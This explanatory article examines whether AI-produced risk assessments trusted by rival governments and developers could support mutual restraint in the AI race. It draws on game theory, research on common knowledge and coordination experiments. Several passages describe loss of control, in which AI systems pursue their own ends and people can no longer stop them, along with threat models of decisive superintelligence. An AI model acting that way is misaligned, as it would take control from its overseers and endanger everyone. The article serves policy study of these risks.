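# Jointly Trusted AI Risk Assessments as a Basis for Mutual Restraint Between Rival Governments and Developers

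## What a jointly trusted risk assessment would be

A jointly trusted risk assessment, or shared assessment, is a statement of how dangerous some development in artificial intelligence is, produced by a process that rival parties have agreed to accept. The parties are the governments and companies competing to build the most capable AI systems. AI systems would do much of the analysis, and people would set the questions and check the work. The hope is that rivals who accept the same account of a danger, and know that the others accept it too, could slow down together. The idea is recent and exists mostly as a sketch.

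A jointly trusted risk assessment is meant to ease a problem that the heads of two leading AI companies described at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing larger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, but he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

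Nobody asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that question, but he came close to the same position on a panel with Hassabis. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he expected AI that is better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, and wished that Hassabis's estimate of five to ten were right. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, also credits Amodei with the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both give that line to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since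 both men said they would like more time.

Such statements may not prove much. Nonzero pointed out that Hassabis's answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", because no one expected the other players to agree any time soon. Support has spread since then, though not in a form that commits anyone to stop first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges Washington to back an international framework able to throttle AI development. Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

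### Racing, restraint and the dangers at issue

The most capable models, called frontier models, are very large neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions or more numerical values, called weights, that computers adjust during training. A single training run can occupy data centres full of specialised chips for months, so only a few developers (companies or state projects that train such models) can afford one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes two simultaneous races, one among companies and one between the United States and China.

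A developer races when it starts a larger training run before it understands the last model, shortens its safety testing to release a product ahead of a rival, or uses AI to build better AI. At Davos, Amodei described the last of these as a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help make the next generation, which then does the same work faster. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Hassabis thought the loop could work in coding and mathematics, where people can check an answer quickly, but was less sure about fields that need physical experiments or hardware. Amodei attributed their disagreement about dates to one question, how fast the loop closes on coding, which is a good example of what an assessor would have to settle.

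Mutual restraint means that rivals slow or stop a line of AI development together, each on condition that the others do too. They might cap the size of training runs, agree on a waiting period before release, or limit how much research they hand over to AI. Development can continue under such restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a managed slowdown between the United States and China called Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) outlines the plan, under which economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

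Restraint is meant to guard against loss of control, misuse and conflict between states. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends of their own and people can no longer stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its case for a halt largely on this danger. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, so nobody can adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at long tasks, and researchers have documented misbehaviour in laboratories and in ordinary use. Misuse means that people do harm with a model that works as its makers intended; Amodei's example was bioterrorism. Conflict could start if a government with a commanding lead in AI used it against others, or if one that feared falling behind attacked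 a rival's project before it succeeded.

Warnings about these dangers do not all encourage restraint. An AI system that nobody controls threatens the country that built it and its rivals, so a warning about it gives everyone the same reason to stop. But a warning that the leader in AI will dominate the rest gives every government a reason to lead. Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay, which Nonzero quotes, that a coalition of democracies should use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". An honest assessment that covered both subjects could encourage both restraint and a race for the lead, and it is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

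The size of the danger matters as well as its kind. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose race carries a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. While that risk is small compared with the profit from a better model, each firm prefers to keep racing whatever the other does. If both would be better off stopping together, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk is large enough, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues, which is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game. Transformer and Axios both described the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis said he would pause if everyone else did, which is the preference of a player in a trust dilemma.

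Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how the risk grows as the technology advances. Real developers do not know this and face threshold uncertainty, meaning they cannot tell at what level of development disaster begins. A shared assessment would be an attempt to narrow that uncertainty for all of them at once and so show them which of the two games they are in.

A jointly trusted risk assessment would leave at least part of Amodei's objection about enforcement unanswered, because an estimate of danger can't enforce an agreement. It could reduce the need for enforcement, though. A party that sincerely wants to stop if the others stop has little to gain by cheating, but it still needs to see what the others are doing.

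Each party also needs some idea of what the others believe. Mutual knowledge of a danger means everyone knows of it, though each may be unsure whether the others do. Common knowledge means everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. A firm that emails each employee privately about a coming closure creates mutual knowledge, while one that tells the whole staff in one room creates common knowledge, or something close to it. At Davos the two chief executives made it common knowledge, at least among those watching, that each was willing to say he would like more time. They did not agree on an estimate of the danger, and no Chinese developer was on the panel.

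### Three things an assessor could produce

The assessor is the AI system, or the group of AI systems and people, that produces the shared assessment. Rivals could ask it for three products, which are important to distinguish.

One product is an estimate of the danger if AI development follows a particular path, including danger from models that nobody has built yet. An invented example is that the chance of a serious loss of control is between 5 and 15 percent if developers hand most of their research to AI systems over the next two years and keep their present safety methods. The evidence for such a figure is indirect. It includes trends in capability, experiments on weaker models, past incidents, and a lot of argument about how well these apply to stronger systems.

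Another kind of assessment is a test result for a single model. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body to run such tests, modeled on the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would check them for dangerous cyber, biological and deception capabilities. Once the tests had proved effective, models from any country could be required to pass them before deployment in the US market. Most board members would be independent.

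The remaining product is a finding on whether a party kept a promise, such as whether a data centre trained only the models its owner had declared. Checking this is called verification. Most of the evidence is in a rival's own buildings and records, so verification is more a problem of access and secrecy than of forecasting.

The products support one another. Test results feed into estimates of danger, and Semafor reported that under Hassabis's plan, discovering major risks in a model could prompt the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. There is nothing to verify until somebody has made a promise, and governments are unlikely to promise a costly halt unless they already believe in the danger.

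The main subject here is the estimate of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If loss of control works that way, a test shortly before release comes late, because the developer has already finished the training run and may have used the model in its own research for months. Such a test can still prevent misuse by the public, and its results may be the best evidence available about the next model. But deciding whether to build that next model requires a judgement about something that does not yet exist, and that judgement would be the hardest for rivals to check. A second laboratory can repeat a test and an inspector can count chips, but nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against the outcome in time to be useful.

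Rival governments could both trust such an estimate while still assuming the worst about each other. They would only need to trust the process that produces it. In its advice on talks between Washington and Beijing, the Center for American Progress likewise calls for "mutual self-interest" and expressly not for "mutual trust".

### Where the idea comes from

The clearest early statement comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) take rapid AI progress to be the greatest driver of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. They argue that AI could also help people manage that risk, and that the applications that do so are worth speeding up. They divide these into epistemic applications, which help people see what is coming, applications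 that help groups coordinate, and applications that automate work on particular hazards, such as AI safety research.

Their paper mentions the shared assessment only once, in a remark that AI forecasting tools with strong track records could, if sufficiently trusted, "help to align expectations between parties". They do not say which parties, or how the trust would come about. They are more explicit about negotiation and treaties. Automated negotiators might help companies and nations find agreements that all of them prefer to racing, and AI inspectors might check compliance without leaking a state's secrets, which human inspectors could not guarantee.

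Much of their argument concerns timing. They say that when progress is rapid, developing a protective tool even a few months sooner could put it in place before the danger it addresses. Market demand will get some tools built without help, but others have less commercial appeal, presumably including tools for arms-control diplomacy. They also observe that one actor can usually accelerate a helpful tool alone, while delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. A university or a single government could build and test a risk assessor alone, but it would become a shared one only when rivals agreed to accept it.

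Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes the tools in more detail. One is a forecasting service that would take a question in ordinary language, turn it into several precise versions, look up how often similar things have happened, and return probabilities with an explanation. Another would run hundreds of simulated futures, with AI systems playing the main actors and a "game master" system judging the effects of their decisions. *Design sketches* also mentions "common knowledge effects", meaning that when many people have access to similar analyses, it becomes harder for anyone to manipulate the story or exploit private information. This is close to what rival developers would need, but Forethought has the general public in mind and does not work out the case of two governments.

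The reservations in the same document are especially relevant to estimates of AI danger. In February 2026 Forethought rated AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones, but found their calibration (whether events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time) inconsistent and said they often fail to recognise when a question lies outside their experience. Past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. The simulated futures have a worse problem, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Researchers can run the tool on historical episodes or compare it with expert opinion, but Forethought concedes that neither fully shows whether a scenario captures real dynamics or is merely a coherent story. Any systematic bias in the game master would affect everything after it. Forethought names trust as the central challenge, but also worries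 that people will rely on the tools too much.

A companion piece, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes AI mediators that hear each side's private position and look for a deal, AI arbitrators that settle disputes, and a confidential auditor that inspects one party's records on another's behalf. Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation "isn't possible today", and neither is the degree of verifiable neutrality that a full AI arbitrator would require. Parties will sometimes gain by misleading even a well-designed mediator. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses do. It also warns that AI companies might use them to collude against everyone else, which is a concern for any scheme in which developers agree among themselves to slow down.

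The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal for a different approach, a joint US-Chinese laboratory that would build one base model, adapt it into a version for each country, and have the countries divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally. This would remove much of the reason to race, so the governments would have less need to agree on how dangerous the race was. But they would have to share the technology itself, which is far more demanding than sharing a judgement about it.

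The researcher Carl Shulman describes something closer to a shared assessment in an interview with 80,000 Hours about trustworthy AI advisers. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He argues that if everyone knew credible AI systems were giving the same advice, politicians could cite it as cover for unpopular decisions and would look much worse for ignoring it. He imagines that honest systems built by opposing political camps would tell their own supporters the same unwelcome facts. This suggests that rival states could each use an assessor trusted at home and, if the assessors' findings agreed, neither state would have to accept a system its adversary had helped to build. Shulman's argument depends on people being able to tell which systems have outstanding judgement. The systems would also have to reach their common answer independently, since models trained on much the same data may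 share the same mistakes.

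## Why both sides must know that both sides know

Even if two rival governments each have an estimate of the danger from an assessor they trust, and the estimates agree, that may not be enough to make either government hold back. Each must also weigh the danger against the value of winning and guess how its rival will respond to the same estimate.

### A race in numbers

Two governments each choose once whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs measure how much they value each outcome. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races and no disaster follows, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0.4. If both race and no disaster follows, each gets 2, since neither pulls clearly ahead and both have spent resources on racing. If a disaster happens, both get 0. A single racer causes a disaster with probability p. If both race, each can cause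 one independently, so the chance of a disaster rises to 1 − (1 − p)².

A government's expected payoff is its payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. This is 5(1 − p) for a lone racer, 0.4(1 − p) for the government it leaves behind, and 2(1 − p)² for each government if both race.

If a government is sure its rival will restrain itself, it gets 3 from restraint and 5(1 − p) from racing, so it prefers restraint only if p is above 0.4. If it is sure its rival will race, it gets 0.4(1 − p) from restraint and 2(1 − p)² from racing, so it prefers restraint only if p is above 0.8. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.4 and a trust dilemma when p is between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so the governments do not need to coordinate.

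| Chance of disaster from one racer (p) | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.00 | 0.32 | 1.28 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | None needed |

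The last column matters most in the trust dilemma. At p = 0.45, holding back is better than racing by 0.25 if the rival holds back, and worse by 0.385 if the rival races. The two choices are equally good when the chance that the rival holds back is 0.385 ÷ (0.385 + 0.25), or about 0.61. A government less confident than that should race, even though it would much prefer that both held back. The confidence needed falls quickly as the danger grows. At p = 0.6, a government should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one in six chance that its rival will do the same.

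An accurate assessment that the danger is low gives neither side a reason to hold back, and it can end restraint that already exists. Suppose both governments believe p is 0.5 and are holding back, and then both accept an assessment that correctly puts it at 0.2. Each now does better by racing, but when both race they get 1.28 each instead of 3, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 36 percent. They could still both hold back, but only under an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it. So anyone who favours restraint for its own sake has a motive to push the assessor's figure upwards, and a rival will know that.

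### Whether the real race is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task, is a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational and well informed and care above all about their own survival.

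Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, racing itself threatens a state's survival. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat great powers would also endanger the state that built it if its makers lost control, and a race gives them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overturn their own democracy. A state that sees all this should prefer mutual restraint to a race.

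In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (reading the column player's figure first). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

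The argument works best against people who already accept both assumptions, as Katzke and Futerman intend. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, with no sudden military leap, has less reason both to race for superintelligence and to fear the race. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state goes ahead. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so it builds. An agreement could change that decision only by making China much less likely to build superintelligence if the United States holds back.

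Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when the race changes from one type of game to another. In their model, two states either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is how much the winner's lead hurts the loser. A catastrophe does harm C. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, σ. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

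For two equally matched states with W = 1 (the winner takes everything) and σ = 0.1, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues make a mutual pause stable once C is above about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once C is above about 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between these two thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. With a milder W of 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. With W back at 1 and σ doubled to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure whether a sprint would succeed has less reason to attempt one.

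Unequally matched states may respond differently to the same danger, even if both accept the same estimate of it. With W still 1 and σ still 0.1, one state could have a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when neither cuts corners. If C is then between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader can do best by pausing while the laggard does best by racing, because cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

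Their model also leaves out the problem that a shared assessment is supposed to solve, because it treats the cost, C, as a single objective number that both states act on. Roussel and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that states hold different beliefs about the cost, and the question of how much each can find out about the other's beliefs. They argue that perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls (mostly American) and the founding of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they do not establish that any government's private estimate has passed a threshold.

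Critics of the trust-dilemma reading can reply that many states value winning more than these models allow, or doubt the danger. In the worked example, raising the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 8 makes racing alone worth 4 at p = 0.5, which is more than mutual restraint, and extends the prisoner's dilemma up to p = 0.625. Even with the original payoffs, one government might believe p is 0.5 while the other believes it is 0.2. The doubter then races whatever the other does, and the believer, if it knows this, does better to race as well.

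An assessment could change a doubter's mind with evidence the doubter trusts, but it would do little about ambition. A government that accepts a figure of 0.5 and still thinks the prize is worth the risk has made no mistake that an assessor could correct. Roussel and colleagues cite a weaker objection from an American Enterprise Institute article, which warned that a moratorium would hand China "an enormous advantage" and pointed to the superintelligence plans of Alibaba's chief executive. This is an argument against a country stopping alone, which hardly anyone in the trust-dilemma camp recommends.

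### What common knowledge adds

Suppose now that the two governments really are in a trust dilemma. The danger is 0.45 and both know it, but each thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the other still believes it is 0.2. A government that believes 0.2 races regardless. So each puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.5 at most, below the 0.61 it needs, and both race even though both want to stop. If each learns that the other knows the danger is 0.45, a new doubt replaces the old one, because neither is sure that the other has learned the same about it.

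Common knowledge removes all such doubts at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of it in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's account, a fact becomes common knowledge through some state of affairs, such as a public announcement. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement occurred, and the announcement indicates to everyone both the fact itself and that everyone else has reason to believe it occurred. From this, people can work out further levels of what each knows about the others' knowledge if they need them.

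The announcement need not tell anyone anything new. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except her own. Everyone can therefore see that somebody is messy. The cook says so aloud, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces, realised that the sauce was on hers, and wiped it at the first ring. Each concludes that she must be messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. The cook told them only what they could all see already, but neither could have worked this out without the announcement. A shared assessment could work in the same way even if both intelligence services already knew everything in it.

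*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. Each way the world might be is a state, and a person's information sorts the states into groups that she cannot tell apart. An event is common knowledge in the actual state if it holds throughout some set of states that contains the actual one and does not split any person's groups. Whenever the true state is in that set, everyone can rule out every state outside it. To test whether an event is common knowledge, one starts with the actual state, adds every state that somebody cannot distinguish from it, then adds every state that somebody cannot distinguish from those, and continues until there are no more to add. The event is common knowledge if it holds in all the resulting states.

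### Confirmations that never suffice

The test explains a puzzle from Rubinstein (1989). *The Electronic Mail Game* shows how different almost common knowledge can be from common knowledge. In a version that fits the worked example, the danger is either 0.2 or 0.45, and both governments agree beforehand that 0.2 has a 10 percent chance. Only government A learns which it is. If it is 0.45, A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

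If A learns that the danger is 0.2, it races. If B receives no message, either the danger is 0.2 or A's message was lost, and B should think it about 92 percent likely that the danger is 0.2. So B races too. Now suppose A knows the danger is 0.45 and has sent its message, but has heard nothing back. Either its message was lost or B's confirmation was. The first is slightly more likely, because B sends a confirmation only if A's message arrives. Since B races if it heard nothing, A thinks the chance that B will hold back is at most 0.4975. A would need that chance to be at least 0.61 to hold back itself, so it races.

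Next, suppose B has received one message, sent its confirmation, and heard nothing more. B is in the same position toward A as A was toward B, so it races too. The reasoning repeats at every later step. After a hundred successful messages, both governments know the danger is 0.45, and both know that both know it, and so on for a hundred levels, yet they still race. In terms of Aumann's test, the governments' uncertainty about whether the last message arrived connects each state to the one before it, back to the state in which the danger is 0.2 and A is certain to race.

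The reasoning breaks down once the needed confidence is below one half, or more exactly, with these messages, below 0.4975. If the higher danger is 0.5 instead of 0.45, the needed confidence is 0.38, so government A can reasonably hold back even if it has received no reply, provided it expects B to hold back after a single message. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that this does not depend on how the two sides communicate. Both sides could still race, because each may expect the other to.

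Real negotiators would not design such a system of confirmations, and Morris and Shin show that a simpler one does better. In it, A sends a single message and B does not confirm it. If the danger is 0.45, A can hold back because it is 99 percent sure that the message arrived, and B can hold back if it receives the message. Each is then well above the 0.61 it needs. Confirmations made things worse because each one gave the governments something new to be unsure about.

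### How close to common knowledge is close enough

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the measure that explains the difference between the two systems. A fact is common belief at confidence level q if everyone believes it with probability at least q, everyone believes with probability at least q that everyone does so, and so on without end. When q is 1, this is, for practical purposes, common knowledge. After A's single message arrives, the danger of 0.45 is common belief at level 0.99, but under the chain of confirmations it is never common belief at level 0.5 or higher, however many messages get through.

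A plan that is stable under common knowledge, with each side strictly worse off for departing from it, remains stable under common belief at some level below 1. In the worked example, if each government is sure of its own reading of 0.45, common belief at level 0.61 is enough to support mutual restraint. Morris and Shin also report a lower limit on how often common belief reaches the needed level, which holds only when that level is below one half. For example, if the higher danger is 0.5 and there is a 10 percent prior chance that it is really 0.2, the higher figure will be common belief at the needed level at least 75 percent of the time, even over a badly designed channel.

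Being confident at each separate level does not guarantee common belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) constructs cases in which the first party is at least 99 percent sure of a fact, at least 99 percent sure that the second party is, at least 99 percent sure that the second party is at least 99 percent sure that the first is, and so on, yet the fact is not common belief even at 51 percent. Monderer and Samet's measure requires each party, at every stage after the first, to be confident that both parties, itself included, hold the belief from the stage before. So a government could satisfy itself on each separate question about its rival and still lack the common belief it needs to act.

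The case for common knowledge is strong when the needed confidence is above one half, but weaker below that. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies players who hear no announcement and have only their own slightly inaccurate estimates of the situation. In the worked example, each government would have a private, nearly correct estimate of p. A government whose estimate is below 0.4 races whatever its rival does. A government whose estimate is just above 0.4 knows that its rival's may well be below, and at that point it needs about 90 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back, so it races too. This makes racing safe for a government with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. Similarly, a government whose estimate is above 0.8 holds back whatever its rival does, which makes holding back safe for a government with an estimate just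 below 0.8, and so on downwards.

The two lines of reasoning meet where the needed confidence is one half, which in the example is at about p = 0.47. At that point, a government that thinks its rival equally likely to race or restrain is indifferent between the two. As the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero, governments race whenever the danger is below 0.47 and restrain whenever it is above. Between 0.40 and 0.47, governments that rely on private estimates will therefore race, although they could have restrained together if the danger had been common knowledge.

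That is a narrow band, and its width depends on the payoffs. If being left behind were as bad as a disaster, the switch would move up to 0.50. Above the switch, in this theory, private estimates lead both sides to restraint without a shared report, while full common knowledge allows two stable outcomes, one of which is a race. Making the danger common knowledge therefore makes restraint possible in some cases where it would otherwise fail, but does not guarantee it, because the governments still have to expect each other to choose it. Fudenberg and Koh's work on what follows a warning is directly relevant here.

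The theory also requires that each government's errors be independent of the other's and that neither learn anything more about what the other believes. The situation is more complicated when governments receive public reports, read each other's speeches and spy on one another. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use the same models to explain why public information often has an effect out of proportion to its content. For example, financial markets react strongly when central bankers state the obvious because, although traders learn little about the economy, they learn a great deal about what other traders have just heard.

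There is also a limit to how finely the response can follow the report. Morris and Shin's 1996 paper describes two friends who want to meet at the same spot on a long street, at one end if the day is dry and the other if it is wet. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. If they can choose any point on the street, their only stable plan is to ignore the weather and always go to the same spot. Under any other plan, each shifts slightly towards where the other would go after a wrong forecast, and these shifts add up until the friends go to the same spot in either weather. Rivals would face a similar problem if each set the size of permitted training runs on a continuous scale, according to its own reading of an imperfectly shared assessment. They would probably do better with two or three fixed levels of restraint agreed beforehand.

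### Why rivals can go on disagreeing

Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Each can infer something about the other's evidence from the other's estimate, so if they still disagree, at least one of them has more to infer. Agreement between rivals might therefore look easy if they only had to exchange estimates.

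Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who describe the assumptions as numerous and strong. Both people must update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They must start with the same priors, so that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Their estimates must also be common knowledge, which in practice means that each must be sure the other is reporting honestly.

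Rival governments meet none of these conditions. An American official and a Chinese official may disagree about AI before either has seen any secret evidence, because one puts more weight on past technology scares or trusts a different group of scientists. Honesty is a harder problem. In the worked example, at p = 0.45, a government that intends to race gets 2.75 if its rival restrains and 0.61 if its rival races, so it would like the rival to believe that the danger is high and that both governments will stop. Sincere and deceitful governments would both announce that they are frightened and ready to hold back, so the announcement proves little. The chief executives' statements at Davos have the same weakness.

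The theorem does indicate what a shared assessment could change. A common method, with assumptions that both governments agree to before they see the result, would partly substitute for common priors. An assessor whose workings both could inspect would replace private reports that neither has reason to believe. Small departures from common knowledge also matter. If the governments' estimates are only common belief at level 0.9, they can differ by as much as 0.1, which in the example is enough to put one government at 0.38, where it races regardless, and the other at 0.48. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two governments that share a wrong starting point will agree on the wrong answer.

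### Experiments on announcements and messages

Nobody could follow an infinite series of beliefs, so the theory might have little to do with how people behave. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this with a story about a butcher and a baker. Participants played the baker, deciding whether to make hot dog buns. That was worth doing only if the butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would do so only when the price of hot dogs was high enough. Participants always learned the day's price, but the experimenters varied how they learned it.

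The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four groups. In the first, a messenger told the baker the price but not the butcher. In the second, the messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew. In the third, the butcher also knew that the messenger would tell the baker, but did not know that the baker knew this. The fourth group heard that a loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone. About 10 percent of the first group tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of the second and third groups. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas et al., 2014) reports that the loudspeaker led to more attempts than any of the messengers did.

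These results fit the theory in direction but not in detail. The theory predicts that people will treat any finite number of messages as worthless when the needed confidence is high, but about half of the participants were willing to take the chance. Governments may be more cautious than the bakers. A baker who guesses wrong is left with a batch of buns, and the butcher gains nothing from the mistake, whereas a government that guesses wrong may fall behind a rival that wanted it to guess wrong.

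De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) studied how people judge whether something is common knowledge in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. They suggest that people combine a limited ability to track who knows what about whom with a simple sense that some events are public. Participants read stories in which two people learned of an event, such as a car crash. In some stories the two saw it together, in others one learned of it without the other knowing, and in others each secretly knew that the other knew. Participants then rated how sure they were that the characters held beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to six levels deep.

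When the characters had seen the event together, participants were 87.7 percent confident that the characters knew about it and 72.5 percent confident that they held beliefs about each other's beliefs six levels deep. In the other two conditions, participants were far less confident that the characters held deep beliefs. Participants also chose among three commentators, one of whom thought the characters had reason to hold beliefs of any depth. When the event was public, 63.3 percent sided with that commentator, but 23.3 percent wrongly did so when one character knew of the event only privately. A second study with animated videos had broadly similar results.

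De Freitas and colleagues measured what people attribute to others but not what they would risk on those attributions, which the hot dog study covers better. They also cite earlier work in which more people chose to hunt a stag together after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that people treat a public event as a reason to coordinate and are much less likely to treat private messages that way. The mistakes people make also matter, because an official who has read a convincing private briefing may assume, perhaps without basis, that the other side has read something similar and drawn the same conclusion.

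### What a report would need in order to create common knowledge

To create common knowledge, a report has to be public, at least among the people whose decisions matter. Separate briefings in Washington and Beijing would create only mutual knowledge. A closed meeting would be enough if both delegations received the same document there and saw each other receive it. If there are more than two parties, they all have to attend the same meeting. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, shows that the game's result persists when several players meet publicly in smaller groups but never all together. A series of bilateral meetings between developers, each open and honest, might therefore leave the group as a whole unable to act.

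The parties should also receive the report at the same moment. Morris and Shin give an example in which messages always arrive, but either instantly or after a short delay, and nobody knows which. Each party wants to wait until it is confident enough that the other has begun. If the confidence required is above one half, neither ever acts, even though the only uncertainty is about a short delay. A release date fixed and announced in advance removes this problem, along with any suspicion that one government got the report early and used the time to train another model.

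Joint endorsement is the hardest condition to meet. A government can publicly receive a report it thinks is worthless, and its rival will know only that it received the report. It has to become common knowledge that both governments accept the finding, so both would have to say so openly, in a form that would be awkward to take back. An endorsement would be more convincing if it came before the result was known, since a government already committed to the method cannot accept only the findings that suit it.

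The finding both governments endorse must be definite enough to act on. If they sign a statement that p is between 0.2 and 0.6, each can privately read it as 0.2 and race, and each knows the other can too. The statement would then settle nothing, even though it was common knowledge. Researchers have tested how narrow such a range has to be before it changes what people do, using laboratory games in which players try to avoid crossing an unknown threshold for disaster.

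## How precise the shared warning must be

The games come from climate economics, where governments have long agreed that a danger exists without doing enough to avoid it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that people can cooperate to avoid a disaster without knowing how bad it would be, but not without knowing what threshold would trigger it.

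### The algebra of a danger line

In their game, each of ten players can buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot pays each player €0.05, whoever bought it. A cheap chip is therefore worth €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who thinks only of herself buys no chips.

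Now suppose a disaster takes €15 from every player if the pot holds fewer than 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. Each player starts with €11 to spend, plus a €20 reserve so that nobody ends up in debt. Not counting the reserve, a player who buys her share when the others buy theirs finishes with €12.50. If she buys nothing while the others buy theirs, the pot falls short and she finishes with €2.75. She should buy if the others do, and buy nothing if they don't. The known threshold has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma.

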